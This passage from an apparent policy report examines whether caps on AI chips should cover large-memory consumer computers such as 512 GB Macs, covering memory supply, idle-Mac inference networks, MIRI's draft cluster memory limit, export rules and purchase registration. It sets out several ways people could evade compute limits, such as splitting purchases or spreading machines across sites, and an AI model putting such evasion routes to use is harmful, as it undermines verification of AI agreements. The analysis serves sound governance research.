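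Supply was still tight when the 512 GB version returned. In July, Cook compared the rise in memory prices to a "100-year flood" (Oreskovic 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). In August, *Apple postQ* (Shrivastava 2026) reported that Apple's management expected the supply limits to get worse. In November, Ternus said memory would cost even more in the last quarter of the year and that prices would keep rising after that. Apple's operating chief, Sabih Khan, expected Macs to be in short supply through the holidays. Apple absorbed some of the cost, and Six Colors reports that Apple forecast a gross margin of 45 to 46 percent, down from about 50 percent earlier in the year.

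### What a cap would do to demand and price

If a cap made data-center chips scarce, some customers would buy desktops instead, which would push desktop prices up. The cap would also reduce the amount of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity that chipmakers need for data centers, which would leave more for desktops and push their prices down. Both effects would increase the number of desktops sold.

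How much demand for unified-memory computers rises depends on how expensive data-center inference becomes. In the central case, a 512 GB Mac at the assumed price of $20,000 breaks even only if data-center inference becomes about eleven times as expensive. At the actual price of $22,299, it would have to become about twelve times as expensive.

Cheaper memory would lower the threshold. If the upgrade to 512 GB went back to $4,000, the M5 Ultra would cost $10,799, and each token would cost about six times as much as in a data center. A cap makes the Mac more competitive both by raising the price of data-center compute and by cutting the Mac's own price roughly in half.

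Under a strict cap, supply would probably be a tighter limit than money. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. One percent of that would buy about 450,000 of the 512 GB Macs at today's price, nearly as many machines as the central estimate of the current stock.

How much memory production a cap would free also depends on its design. A limit on making new chips would free some, since memory makers would no longer need to supply those chips. A rule that only required owners to move existing chips into monitored facilities, as in much of Scher and colleagues' draft, would free very little unless it also discouraged companies from ordering more. The memory in retired accelerators could not be reused, because it is permanently fixed beside the processor.

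### How much memory a cap would free

By a common rule of thumb, HBM, the stacked memory in data-center chips, takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. NVIDIA's B200 has 180 GB of HBM, so each B200 that NVIDIA didn't build would free enough capacity for about 540 GB of ordinary memory, or one 512 GB Mac. Data-center servers also contain ordinary memory for their main processors, so the capacity freed might be closer to two Macs for each B200.

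Macs built with the missing chip's memory would replace little of the lost capacity. About 90 Macs, with a range of about 20 to 180, match the token output of one chip of the B200's generation when both serve a model like R1. One or two Macs would therefore replace 0.5 to 10 percent of the missing chip's output, and about 1 to 2 percent in the central case. Manufacturers could spread the same memory over more machines with 128 or 256 GB each, which together would have more processors and produce more tokens with smaller models. That would replace several times as much of the lost capacity, but most of it would still be missing.

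The total could still be large compared with today's stock. If world capacity grew from 15 million to 45 million H100-equivalents during 2026, chipmakers added the equivalent of about 13 million B200s. Halting that production completely would free enough memory each year for at least 13 million 512 GB Macs, half the number of computers Apple now sells a year.

The next table shows what the total stock would be after three years at different rates of production. It starts from the central estimate of 25,000 H100-equivalents and counts 20 new machines as one H100.

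| Large machines built per year | Consumer capacity after three years | Share under a freeze | Share if halved | Share if cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (about the recent pace) | 55,000 H100s | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 175,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 5 million | 775,000 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 13 million (all the freed memory) | 1,975,000 | 3.8% | 7.3% | 28% |

Consumer machines reach a tenth of total capacity only with both a deep cut in data-center chips and several million new machines a year. These figures again assume that every machine runs all day and that the remaining data-center chips stay as productive as they are now.

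### How fast output could grow

If the average Mac has 16 to 20 GB of memory, the 26 million that Apple sells in a year contain 420 to 520 million gigabytes. A million 512 GB Macs would contain 512 million gigabytes, so making that many a year would require Apple to roughly double the memory it buys for Macs. The increase would be small for the memory industry. The whole PC industry shipped 15.8 million fewer computers in July to September 2026 than a year earlier. At 16 GB each, those 15.8 million computers would have used enough memory for nearly half a million 512 GB Macs.

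Apple competes for memory better than most companies. MacRumors noted in March that Apple could secure supplies more easily than smaller rivals. In the July to September quarter, Apple increased its commitments to buy components and manufacturing by $33 billion, which Six Colors attributes to the memory crisis. But even Apple sold no 512 GB Mac Studio for nearly eight months of 2026. It seems to have preferred putting scarce memory into laptops and phones, since one 512 GB Mac Studio uses as much memory as 32 laptops with 16 GB each. Apple has to charge a great deal for such a Mac Studio to make it worth producing.

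Processors are the other main constraint. The M5 Ultra has 80 GPU cores, while the M6 in a Mac mini has 12, so an M5 Ultra takes perhaps six or seven times as much silicon. Building a million a year would use about as much silicon as 6 or 7 million small Mac chips, around a quarter of Apple's yearly total. Building five million would use more than all of Apple's small Mac chips combined. Apple would have to move capacity from other products or buy more from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

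Some of that capacity is already becoming available. Khan said in November that TSMC's new 2-nanometer lines, which make the M6 and the latest iPhone chip, had relieved pressure on the older lines. A cap would free much more if it stopped NVIDIA and others from ordering. An M5 Ultra and a B200 are both large chips made of several dies, so each B200 not made might also free enough silicon for about one M5 Ultra. However, the companies don't all use the same manufacturing process, and TSMC can't simply move a chip design from one process to another, so Apple would benefit most from capacity on the processes it already uses.

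Assembly is less likely to hold production back. Omdia reports that PC makers and the factories that build for them began cutting production in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects PC shipments to fall 24 percent in the fourth quarter and another 7 percent in 2027. Those factories will have spare capacity, although mounting memory beside a large processor takes more specialized equipment than assembling an ordinary PC.

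These limits suggest that Apple could reach several hundred thousand large machines a year within months of a cap, mostly by buying memory that data centers no longer needed. Reaching one or two million a year would probably take one to two years, because Apple would have to commit to the chips well before selling them. For 5 million or more, memory makers would have to switch production lines away from HBM, TSMC would have to reassign a good deal of capacity, and buyers would have to spend over $50 billion a year even at $10,799 each. No published forecast covers this case, so these rates are judgments based on the pace of Apple's recovery in 2026.

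NVIDIA might expand production faster than Apple. A cap would leave it with idle engineers and spare manufacturing capacity, and it already sells unified-memory machines to consumers. It could make a larger version of the GB10 chip with more memory and bandwidth, or build many more of the current one. Unless a rule prevented it, the larger chip could come much closer to an H100's performance than today's desktops do. The figure of 20 machines per H100 would then be too high, and an analyst would need to recalculate it for the new chip before relying on any of the shares above.

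## What scattered machines can do together

The 500,000 large-memory machines in the central estimate, equal to about 25,000 H100s, sit on separate desks rather than in one data center. How much they can do together depends on how often they have to exchange data. Some uses require almost no exchange, so the machines can do as much scattered as they would in one building. Other uses require an exchange many times per second, which works only over short, fast links.

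| Use | What the machines exchange | Link needed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's private use | nothing | none |
| Independent agents, one per machine | tasks and results, as text | any internet connection |
| Paid service on idle computers | requests and replies, as text | any internet connection |
| Practice answers for reinforcement learning | new weights every round, answers in return | fast internet connection |
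| One large model split over several machines | partial results for every token | local network or direct cable |

### Separate requests and split models

Sending text takes far less time than generating it. A 10,000-token prompt takes up about 40 KB, which a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second sends in 16 milliseconds. A Mac that writes 50 tokens per second then needs 40 seconds for a 2,000-token answer. The connection is idle nearly all the time, so adding machines raises total output almost in proportion.

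A model split over the internet is much slower. If four Macs shared every layer of Muse Spark Open, they would exchange results 124 times per token. At 30 milliseconds per message, each token would take 3.7 seconds. Giving each Mac its own block of layers would reduce the exchanges to about four per token, which would take 0.12 seconds. Adding roughly 0.04 seconds of computation, one user would get about six tokens per second. Long prompts would still be a problem. An 8,192-token prompt produces 117 MB of intermediate results, which would take 47 seconds to send from each Mac to the next at 20 Mb/s.

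Training has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, which take up about as much space as the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking compliance with a treaty by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. Inspectors would allow a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer requests in text but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run.

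Independent agents matter most for a cap on the number of AI systems at work. If one busy agent on an M5 Ultra writes 1 to 6 million tokens a day, a thousand such Macs write 1 to 6 billion, wherever they are. The agents can divide up a project and send each other finished files, as remote workers do. But adding agents doesn't make any of them more capable, because each can only use a model that fits on its own machine.

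### Offices with idle Macs

Apple already uses its employees' idle Macs this way. *Minions* (Li, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that splits a large job into subtasks and queues them. Each idle Mac takes a subtask, runs it on a model stored on its own drive and uploads the result. While working, it reports to the system every five minutes. If the reports stop, perhaps because the owner closed the laptop, the system gives the subtask to another Mac.

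Some jobs at Apple that had waited more than ten hours for a data-center chip could often start within minutes with Minions. Li and colleagues say that worries about confidential data limited participation, even for work inside the company, so Minions lets each team keep its own pool of machines. They don't report how many Macs took part or how much the machines produced.

Skywalker Sound, the film-sound studio, has more suitable machines than most companies. It owns more than 200 Mac Studios, each with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, according to *MCCL* (Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that at least 100 of these are idle for 12 hours every night, which is about a quarter of the fleet's total hours. If owners everywhere made a quarter of their machines' hours available, the central estimate would fall from 25,000 H100s to about 6,000.

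The studio wanted to use the Macs' idle hours to train its audio models. In a test with a small image model of 113.5 million parameters, 24 Macs trained 23 times as fast as one. About 5.5 Macs matched one A100, the NVIDIA data-center chip before the H100, so 100 idle Macs would match about 18 A100s for this kind of work.

That result doesn't carry over to large language models. The Macs exchanged 454 MB of gradients at each step, while a model with 32 billion parameters would have 64 GB of gradients at 16 bits each. Exchanging those over the studio's network would take about 100 seconds per step.

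For inference, the same network could run one large model if each Mac held a block of layers, but not if each layer were split across the Macs. Sasso and colleagues measured a round trip of 0.59 milliseconds, about the same as over Thunderbolt before it supported RDMA.

### Networks that pay owners

People have lent spare computing time to strangers for decades. Starting in 1999, SETI@home used home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. LHC@home distributes work for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and its volunteers' machines range from a gaming PC to a server with 96 processors. Both projects split their work into pieces that computers could finish separately, as Minions does.

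Newer networks sell computers' spare time for AI. GamerHash pools contributors' graphics cards and shows the connected devices and their memory on a public dashboard. Darkbloom, a project of the company Eigen Labs, does the same with Macs. A customer sends a request to a central coordinator, which passes it to an idle Mac that already has the right AI model.

Darkbloom is still very small. Bankless' *Eigen Labs Is Turning Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network* reports the network's own figures for its public test, which peaked at 250 Macs online and served more than 600 million tokens. One data-center chip in DeepSeek's service generated about 93 million tokens a day, or handled about 430 million including prompts. Darkbloom's total is therefore between one and seven days of work for one such chip, depending on whether that total includes prompts. DeepSeek's chips also ran a far larger model.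 Darkbloom offered only Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss during the test, according to Bankless' *Eigen's Private Inference Play*. The low output may reflect a lack of customers as much as a lack of capacity.

Darkbloom charges $0.07 per million output tokens for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and $0.165 for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which it says is half the usual price. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists a higher price for the same Gemma model, $0.25 or more, and $0.75 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen.

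Owners receive all the revenue from inference during the public test. They also get a reward for staying online, which Darkbloom's *Earnings Calculator* puts at $10 a month for a Mac with 24 GB of memory and $40 for one with 512 GB.

Renting out a Mac for AI inference pays too little to justify buying one. At the end of October, Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* put earnings at $1.23 a day, which barely covers the electricity for a Mac Studio running at full power. Even with free electricity, a 512 GB Mac would take about 50 years to pay for itself at that rate, or about five years if a cap raised inference prices tenfold.

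Darkbloom warned owners to expect even less, because data centers keep getting cheaper. Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, said that output per NVIDIA cluster had risen about twentyfold in 2026. The figure is rough and comes from a competitor, but if it is even partly right, the estimate of 20 Macs per H100-class chip is too favorable to the Macs.

Privacy is the harder problem for a service like this, since the customer's text ends up on a stranger's computer. Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* describes the main protections. The program on each Mac blocks the usual tools for reading its memory, and Apple's security hardware helps confirm that the Mac is running the approved software. The network repeats these checks regularly.

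The protection is weaker than Darkbloom's home page suggests. The page advertises end-to-end encryption and a coordinator that can't read requests. But according to Darkbloom's documentation, the coordinator decrypts each request in memory to route and bill for it, and the program on the Mac also handles the text unencrypted. Customers therefore have to trust Eigen Labs as well as the security of the owner's Mac. That may be acceptable for summarizing public documents, but many companies would refuse to send confidential ones.

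### Practice answers for reinforcement learning

Spare inference capacity can also help train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers to practice problems, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and each answer is independent of the others, so scattered machines can do it while a single cluster does the rest of the training.

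*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of outside contributors' machines. In each round, those machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems. The company's cluster trained on the answers and sent out 62 GB of new weights, which took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone at about 590 Mb/s. Training on each round took about 22 minutes. The cluster rarely had to wait for answers because the contributors' machines generated the next set while it trained.

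Since anyone could contribute, Prime Intellect also had to check that the answers came from the right model. Each machine sent a compact record of its calculations, which a trusted computer could check up to 100 times as fast as the machine had written the answer. The finished model scored 78.8 on a mathematics competition test, up from 76.6 for the starting model. The gain was small, but the starting model had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning.

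Consumer machines probably played a small part. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer graphics cards can write the answers, but they don't say how many did. At 16 bits per weight, the model needed about twice the memory of the largest gaming card. Some contributors supplied whole H100 servers, and only 18 contributors are thanked by name in the paper. A 128 GB Mac has enough memory for the model, but the paper doesn't mention any Macs.

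Larger numbers of home computers have taken part in training smaller models. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network by the company Gensyn in which thousands of volunteers' machines, such as MacBooks, each trained a model of under 10 billion parameters. The machines shared their models' answers as text, so they didn't need to send weights. In a separate controlled test with eight models of 0.5 billion parameters, models that took half their practice answers from the others earned 94 percent more reward than models that trained alone. This method improves many small models but doesn't produce one large model.

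For a large model, the main obstacle at home is downloading new weights. At 100 Mb/s, INTELLECT-2's 62 GB would take 83 minutes, about as long as nearly four rounds of training. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends only the changes to the weights, since only about 1 to 3 percent of them change in each round. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this made the transfer 79 times smaller. Even a fortyfold reduction would cut INTELLECT-2's download to about two minutes.

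Generating training answers with slightly outdated weights does little harm. In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from its earlier versions. Training remained stable with versions up to six steps old but broke down at eleven. Remote machines generated the answers, while four A100s updated the weights.

The same division of work is possible with much larger models. Ruan and colleagues cite the software company Cursor, which spread the training of a trillion-parameter model over three regions. But Ruan and colleagues ran their own tests on rented data-center chips, so neither case shows that home computers could do the same.

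In INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as training on them. A developer under a cap who moved all of the generation to uncapped machines could use every capped chip for training and complete up to 5.5 times as many rounds. This gain applies only to the reinforcement-learning stage, and it requires sending the weights to other people's computers, which suits an open-weight developer but not a company that guards its models.

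The stock of these machines is too small to add much to the world's total computing power for AI, though it could help one small developer a great deal. Running around the clock, machines equivalent to 25,000 H100s could write answers for about 5,600 H100s of training. By comparison, about 5 million H100-equivalents would remain after a 90 percent cut in data-center chips.

### Who gains most, and how visible bulk buying is

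Individuals and small firms gain the most from these machines. They often own them already for other work, so using them in idle hours costs little more than the electricity.

A large buyer gets much less for the money from Macs than from data-center chips. Matching one H100 takes about 20 of the 512 GB Macs, which together cost $446,000 at current prices, while the chip itself cost about $31,000 in 2025. The buyer would also need space, power and staff to maintain them. Large organizations would therefore consider Macs mainly if a cap kept them from getting enough data-center chips.

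Bulk buying would also attract attention. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this point about consumer graphics processors in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they argue for exempting those chips from controls. They doubt that enough of the chips exist for anyone to stockpile them on a large scale, and they add that the effort would become more obvious as one buyer's share grew.

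We can test the argument for Macs using the central estimate of the stock, recent sales of about 200,000 large machines a year, and the price of the 512 GB version.

| Macs bought | Equivalent in H100s | Share of current stock | Share of one year's sales | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.04% | 0.1% | $4.5 million |
| 5,000 | 250 | 1% | 2.5% | $110 million |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 10% | 25% | $1.1 billion |
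| 500,000 | 25,000 | 100% | 250% | $11 billion |

The argument is convincing for large purchases. A buyer who took a quarter of a year's sales would have the equivalent of 2,500 H100s, far fewer than one large AI company uses. Apple would notice an order of that size, since it had trouble supplying ordinary customers in 2026. The 512 GB version is only part of the stock, so purchases of it would take up an even larger share than the table gives.

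The argument is much weaker for small holdings. Skywalker Sound owns more than 200 Mac Studios for ordinary studio work, a tiny share of the market. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing power for inference and fine-tuning. They expect this to do little harm because such actors probably wouldn't have the weights of powerful models. That reasoning doesn't apply to models whose weights are already published.

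Market share is also hard to judge from outside, because the size of the stock is so uncertain that 5,000 Macs could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 percent of it. Apple and its distributors know their own sales far better than any outside analyst.

The argument that bulk buying would stand out would weaken further if the market grew. If makers sold 5 million large machines a year, an order for 50,000 would be 1 percent of annual sales instead of 25 percent. Bulk buying would therefore stand out least when consumer machines add the most capacity.

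## Deciding whether a cap should count these machines

Most proposals for limiting AI chips leave out consumer computers, but one of the most detailed would restrict a group of three large-memory Macs, probably by accident. Whether a cap should count such machines depends on its purpose. A cap on training could reasonably exempt them. A cap on the number of AI systems running could also start with an exemption, but it would have to limit sales if makers began building millions of large-memory machines a year.

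### The memory limit in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require owners to keep any large cluster of AI chips in a monitored facility. The first version, from November 2025, measured clusters only by arithmetic speed and set the limit at 16 H100s, or 15,824 TFLOP/s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a memory limit, so the rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their computers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

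Three 512 GB Macs in one room have 1,536 GB of memory, which is over the memory limit, but it would take 114 to 144 of them to exceed the arithmetic limit. The table shows how many M5 Ultras one person could keep under each measure of the 16-H100 limit.

| Measure | 16 H100s | 512 GB M5 Ultras allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 1,280 GB | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 53,600 GB/s | 43 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 15,824 TFLOP/s | 113–143 |
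| Tokens generated with a large model | – | about 320 (range 80–640) |

The three Macs have less than half the arithmetic speed of a single H100. They cost about $67,000, while Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at $500,000. They chose 16 as the limit partly because so few individuals own that many, and they wanted a limit that nobody would cross by accident, for example by keeping a few old game consoles.

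Six Macs with 256 GB each would also exceed the memory limit, as would eleven with 128 GB each. Skywalker Sound's 200 Mac Studios together have about 20 times that limit. If every Mac's memory counts, an office with 81 ordinary 16 GB laptops would exceed it too.

The draft's wording leaves some doubt about whether Macs count. It defines AI chips as chips designed mainly for AI, but adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The notes are broader and call for monitoring any chips that can train or run AI, which would include Macs, once a cluster is over the limit.

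Whether a cluster of Macs exceeds the limit also depends on which memory counts. MIRI's explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no Mac has, but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could mean any memory that a Mac's GPU can use. By default, macOS lets the GPU use about 384 GB of a 512 GB machine, so on that reading three Macs would have 1,152 GB and stay under the limit. Their owner could raise the GPU's share to 90 percent with a single command on each machine, which would bring the total to 1,382 GB and put the cluster over the legal limit.

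Governments would have 120 days to bring all covered clusters into monitored facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a data center and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, because many companies already rent computers in the cloud. But someone who bought Macs to keep confidential work at home would lose the main benefit of owning them.

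### Why MIRI added the limit

MIRI wanted to make secret training harder. Under the first version, someone could have spread thousands of chips over many sites, each small enough to escape registration, and trained one model over the internet. MIRI simulated this approach, based on published experiments with distributed training, and found that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might report the operation and more places for inspectors to find.

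The memory limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. An A100, the predecessor to the H100, can have the same 80 GB of memory but does less than a third as much arithmetic per second. The arithmetic limit alone would allow 50 A100s at one site, while the memory limit allows only 16.

Macs have even more memory relative to their speed, so the same argument applies. About 500 M5 Ultras, running at half their peak speed for a year, could perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft allows for a training run. Training doesn't require the 512 GB version if many machines share the model. With 96 GB each, the 500 Macs would cost $3.4 million, compared with about $2 million for the 64 H100s that could do the same arithmetic. The Macs would fit in four or five unmonitored sites under the arithmetic limit but need 39 under the memory limit.

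But nobody has trained a large language model on Macs this way, and exchanging the gradients would be very slow even over an office network. Someone trying to train a model in secret would have better options, such as gaming cards.

MIRI could keep most of the benefit without affecting small groups of Macs by counting memory only when a cluster also has at least the arithmetic speed of, say, four H100s. Seventeen A100s would still be over the limit, but three Macs, the office with 81 laptops and probably even Skywalker Sound would not. Applying the limit only to HBM would be simpler and would also leave Macs out, but it would ignore the memory of gaming cards, which isn't HBM either.

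### What the draft allows people to run

The draft restricts training and leaves people free to use existing models. Developers have already released the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using them. They would ban only large modifications, defined as further training with more than 10^23 operations. The three Macs would need one and a half to two years at half speed to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft begins to require approval.

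The draft could still become a cap on chips, because one article would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips companies make each year. The limit is meant to prevent a country from building up enough capacity to leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. Inspectors would start with HBM factories and the production of advanced processors. A limit based on HBM would miss the M5 Ultra, and memory makers could use the freed capacity to make ordinary memory.

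Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". It would be odd for the same draft to require inspections of three Macs in a spare room, which is another reason to think MIRI didn't intend this result.

### What other proposals do about consumer hardware

Proposals for governing AI chips usually exclude consumer machines, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes. The reasons vary, and some are more convincing than others when applied to Macs.

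Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics processors, provided that makers limit how useful the chips are for large-scale computing and governments stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Governments could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their chips went to ordinary consumers. They could also put a small tax on chips that can run any software or have very fast networking, so that most buyers would choose more restricted devices, such as game consoles.

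Aarne and Petrie also argue that restrictions on new consumer chips would do little against criminals, since governments couldn't practically recall the ones already sold. That argument is weaker for 512 GB Macs, because far fewer of them exist than gaming cards, and most of the machines that could exist in five years haven't been built yet.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why a low limit is hard to enforce. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the arithmetic speed of 33 H100s. To verify how people use tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. They avoid this problem by considering only the use of thousands of data-center chips over several months, but concede that a dangerous model might not need that scale to do harm.

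The combined computing power of all large-memory consumer machines may be smaller than the measurement error of any verification system. The central estimate puts it at the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 40 times the consumer machines' 25,000 H100s, although the missing chips vary in speed. A government trying to measure total capacity would learn more from finding those chips than from counting Macs.

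Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics processors and CPUs out of their analysis and say that further research should determine whether these could be used to violate an agreement. They also show that small sites are hard to find. Satellites can reliably identify a data center with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Matching the arithmetic speed of those 100 H100s would take 700 to 900 M5 Ultras, which could be spread across hundreds of buildings.

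Other proposals set the limit much higher than MIRI does, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for clusters above 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit ten times higher. It would take 700 to 900 M5 Ultras to reach the first limit and 7,000 to 9,000 to reach the second, so practically no Mac owner would be affected by either.

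Scher tentatively expects an agreement to cover the powerful desktop cards that NVIDIA markets for AI, because many are within a factor of three of data-center chips. The M5 Ultra does arithmetic much more slowly than those cards, but a test based on marketing might still include it, since Apple now advertises the Mac Studio for running large models.

### Where an M5 Ultra falls under US export rules

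The United States already sorts chips by performance to decide which ones companies need a license to export. The rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so a chip doesn't get a higher rating just for using shorter numbers. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An M5 Ultra running at 110 to 140 TFLOP/s has a TPP of 1,760 to 2,240. Using 8-bit whole numbers wouldn't raise it, because the chip does nearly twice as many operations with half as many bits.

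The rules also consider performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This prevents companies from getting around the limit by selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one. The October 2023 version covers these combinations:

| TPP | Performance density at which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
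| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| below 1,600 | never |

Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers don't design or market them for data centers.

Apple doesn't publish the M5 Ultra's area. To reach a density of 3.2, the chip would have to be smaller than 550 to 700 square millimeters. The M1 Max of 2021 measured about 430, and the M5 Ultra contains two chips of similar class, so its total area is probably about 860 and its density between 2 and 2.6. It would then be outside the rules even without the exemption for consumer products. NVIDIA's GB10, with a TPP of about 1,600 to 2,000, is near the same threshold and may need the exemption if the chip is small.

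However, the exemption ends at 4,800, even for products sold only to consumers. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit, and the company made a slower version for China. An Apple chip would reach 4,800 at 300 TFLOP/s, a little over twice the M5 Ultra's estimated speed. The increase from the M3 Ultra to the M5 Ultra was proportionally larger than that, so a future Ultra could plausibly reach the limit.

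In January 2026 the Commerce Department added memory bandwidth to the criteria for some exports to China. It now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The M5 Ultra has about a tenth of that TPP and a fifth of that bandwidth.

None of these tests covers how much memory a chip can use, which is the one measure where the Mac is ahead of an H100. The rules also rate each chip separately, so a hundred Macs in one room are no more restricted than one. A cap that borrowed the export rules would therefore not count any of today's Macs. The rules do seem to identify data-center chips well. Aarne and Petrie observe that after the 2023 update, widespread smuggling replaced companies' legal workarounds.

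### Exempting every consumer machine

A full exemption is the simplest option. It places no burden on ordinary users, needs no inspectors and leaves little capacity uncounted today. It would fail if makers responded by building much more powerful consumer machines, such as one with a larger version of NVIDIA's GB10.

An upper limit for each exempt machine would prevent that. One possible limit is the export rules' 4,800 TPP. Today's Macs are well below it, and an H100 has more than three times as much. The RTX 4090 also exceeds it, so governments that wanted to exempt gaming cards would have to set the limit somewhat higher. A limit on arithmetic alone would still let makers add memory and bandwidth, so the exemption could also limit bandwidth to, for example, 2,000 GB/s. That wouldn't affect today's Macs or gaming cards but would cover a desktop with HBM.

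### Limiting memory, bandwidth or arithmetic

A memory limit affects the machines that can hold the largest open models, but not gaming PCs and small Macs, which can run models that are often only months behind. It also restricts people who use a lot of memory for film, music or scientific work and may never run a language model. A limit on single machines, such as a license for anything above 256 GB, would affect far fewer people than a limit on all the machines in a building. Buyers could get around it by connecting two smaller machines, though they would get slower answers per machine and need more equipment.

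A memory limit would also become less effective over time, because models of any given ability keep shrinking. Governments could leave the limit unchanged and let those models spread to machines below it, or lower it until it covered ordinary laptops.

A bandwidth limit would better reflect how fast a machine generates text for one user. But the RTX 5090 gaming card reads its memory at about 1,800 GB/s, faster than the M5 Ultra, so any limit low enough to cover the Mac would also cover the gaming card. An arithmetic limit has the same problem to a greater degree, because by Baker and colleagues' figures it takes three gaming cards to match one H100, but seven to nine Macs. Supporters could rightly reply that gaming cards also contribute to AI capacity and should be treated the same way, but that would mean regulating millions of gamers for a fairly small gain.

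### Limiting fast links

Apple could turn off RDMA over Thunderbolt in a software update, and a government could require it to. Clusters of Macs would then run the largest models much more slowly, at about 5 tokens per second instead of 25 in Weinbach's test. Few other users would notice, since drives and screens don't use the feature.

But the rule would not affect machines that work separately, as most do. Owners could also keep an older version of macOS or write their own software, as Hellas did for Linux. And 5 tokens per second is still fast enough for someone willing to wait.

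Slow links are also becoming less of an obstacle to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Al Ramiah and colleagues, who warn that network restrictions are increasingly questionable because developers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need. It also cites Mueller, who considers AI to be ordinary distributed computing and thinks governments could control it only by controlling all such computing. Mueller's conclusion goes too far for inference with the largest models, which still needs either a lot of memory in one machine or a fast connection, but it is a better argument against relying on link speed to prevent training.

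*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for traffic that resembles distributed training, but that skilled operators might disguise it. Ordinary inference would be even harder to spot, because a prompt and its answer look like any other text.

### Registering large purchases

Apple and its distributors could report anyone who buys more than, say, 20 large-memory machines in a year, which together have roughly the token output of one H100. Individuals and most small companies would never have to register. Film studios and universities would have some paperwork. The reports would also give governments a much better idea of how many machines exist.

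Registration would miss machines that people already own, and a buyer could evade it by spreading purchases over many names and stores. Spreading purchases this way is easy for 50 machines but hard for 5,000, at least while the market is small. Governments would therefore need to start collecting registration data before sales grew.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but they decided against a full register. That threshold would cover purchases of about eight or more M5 Ultras if measured by arithmetic speed, but even a single Mac with 96 GB if measured by memory. A purchase register therefore needs the same correction as the cluster limit.

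### Capping memory production

Governments could also limit supply by capping memory production. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data-center chips and most ordinary memory, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

A cap on all memory would work, but it would hurt everyone who needs a phone, a car or a computer. The 2026 memory shortage, which raised PC prices and cut sales, gives some idea of the harm. Capping only HBM would avoid that harm but push memory production toward consumer machines.

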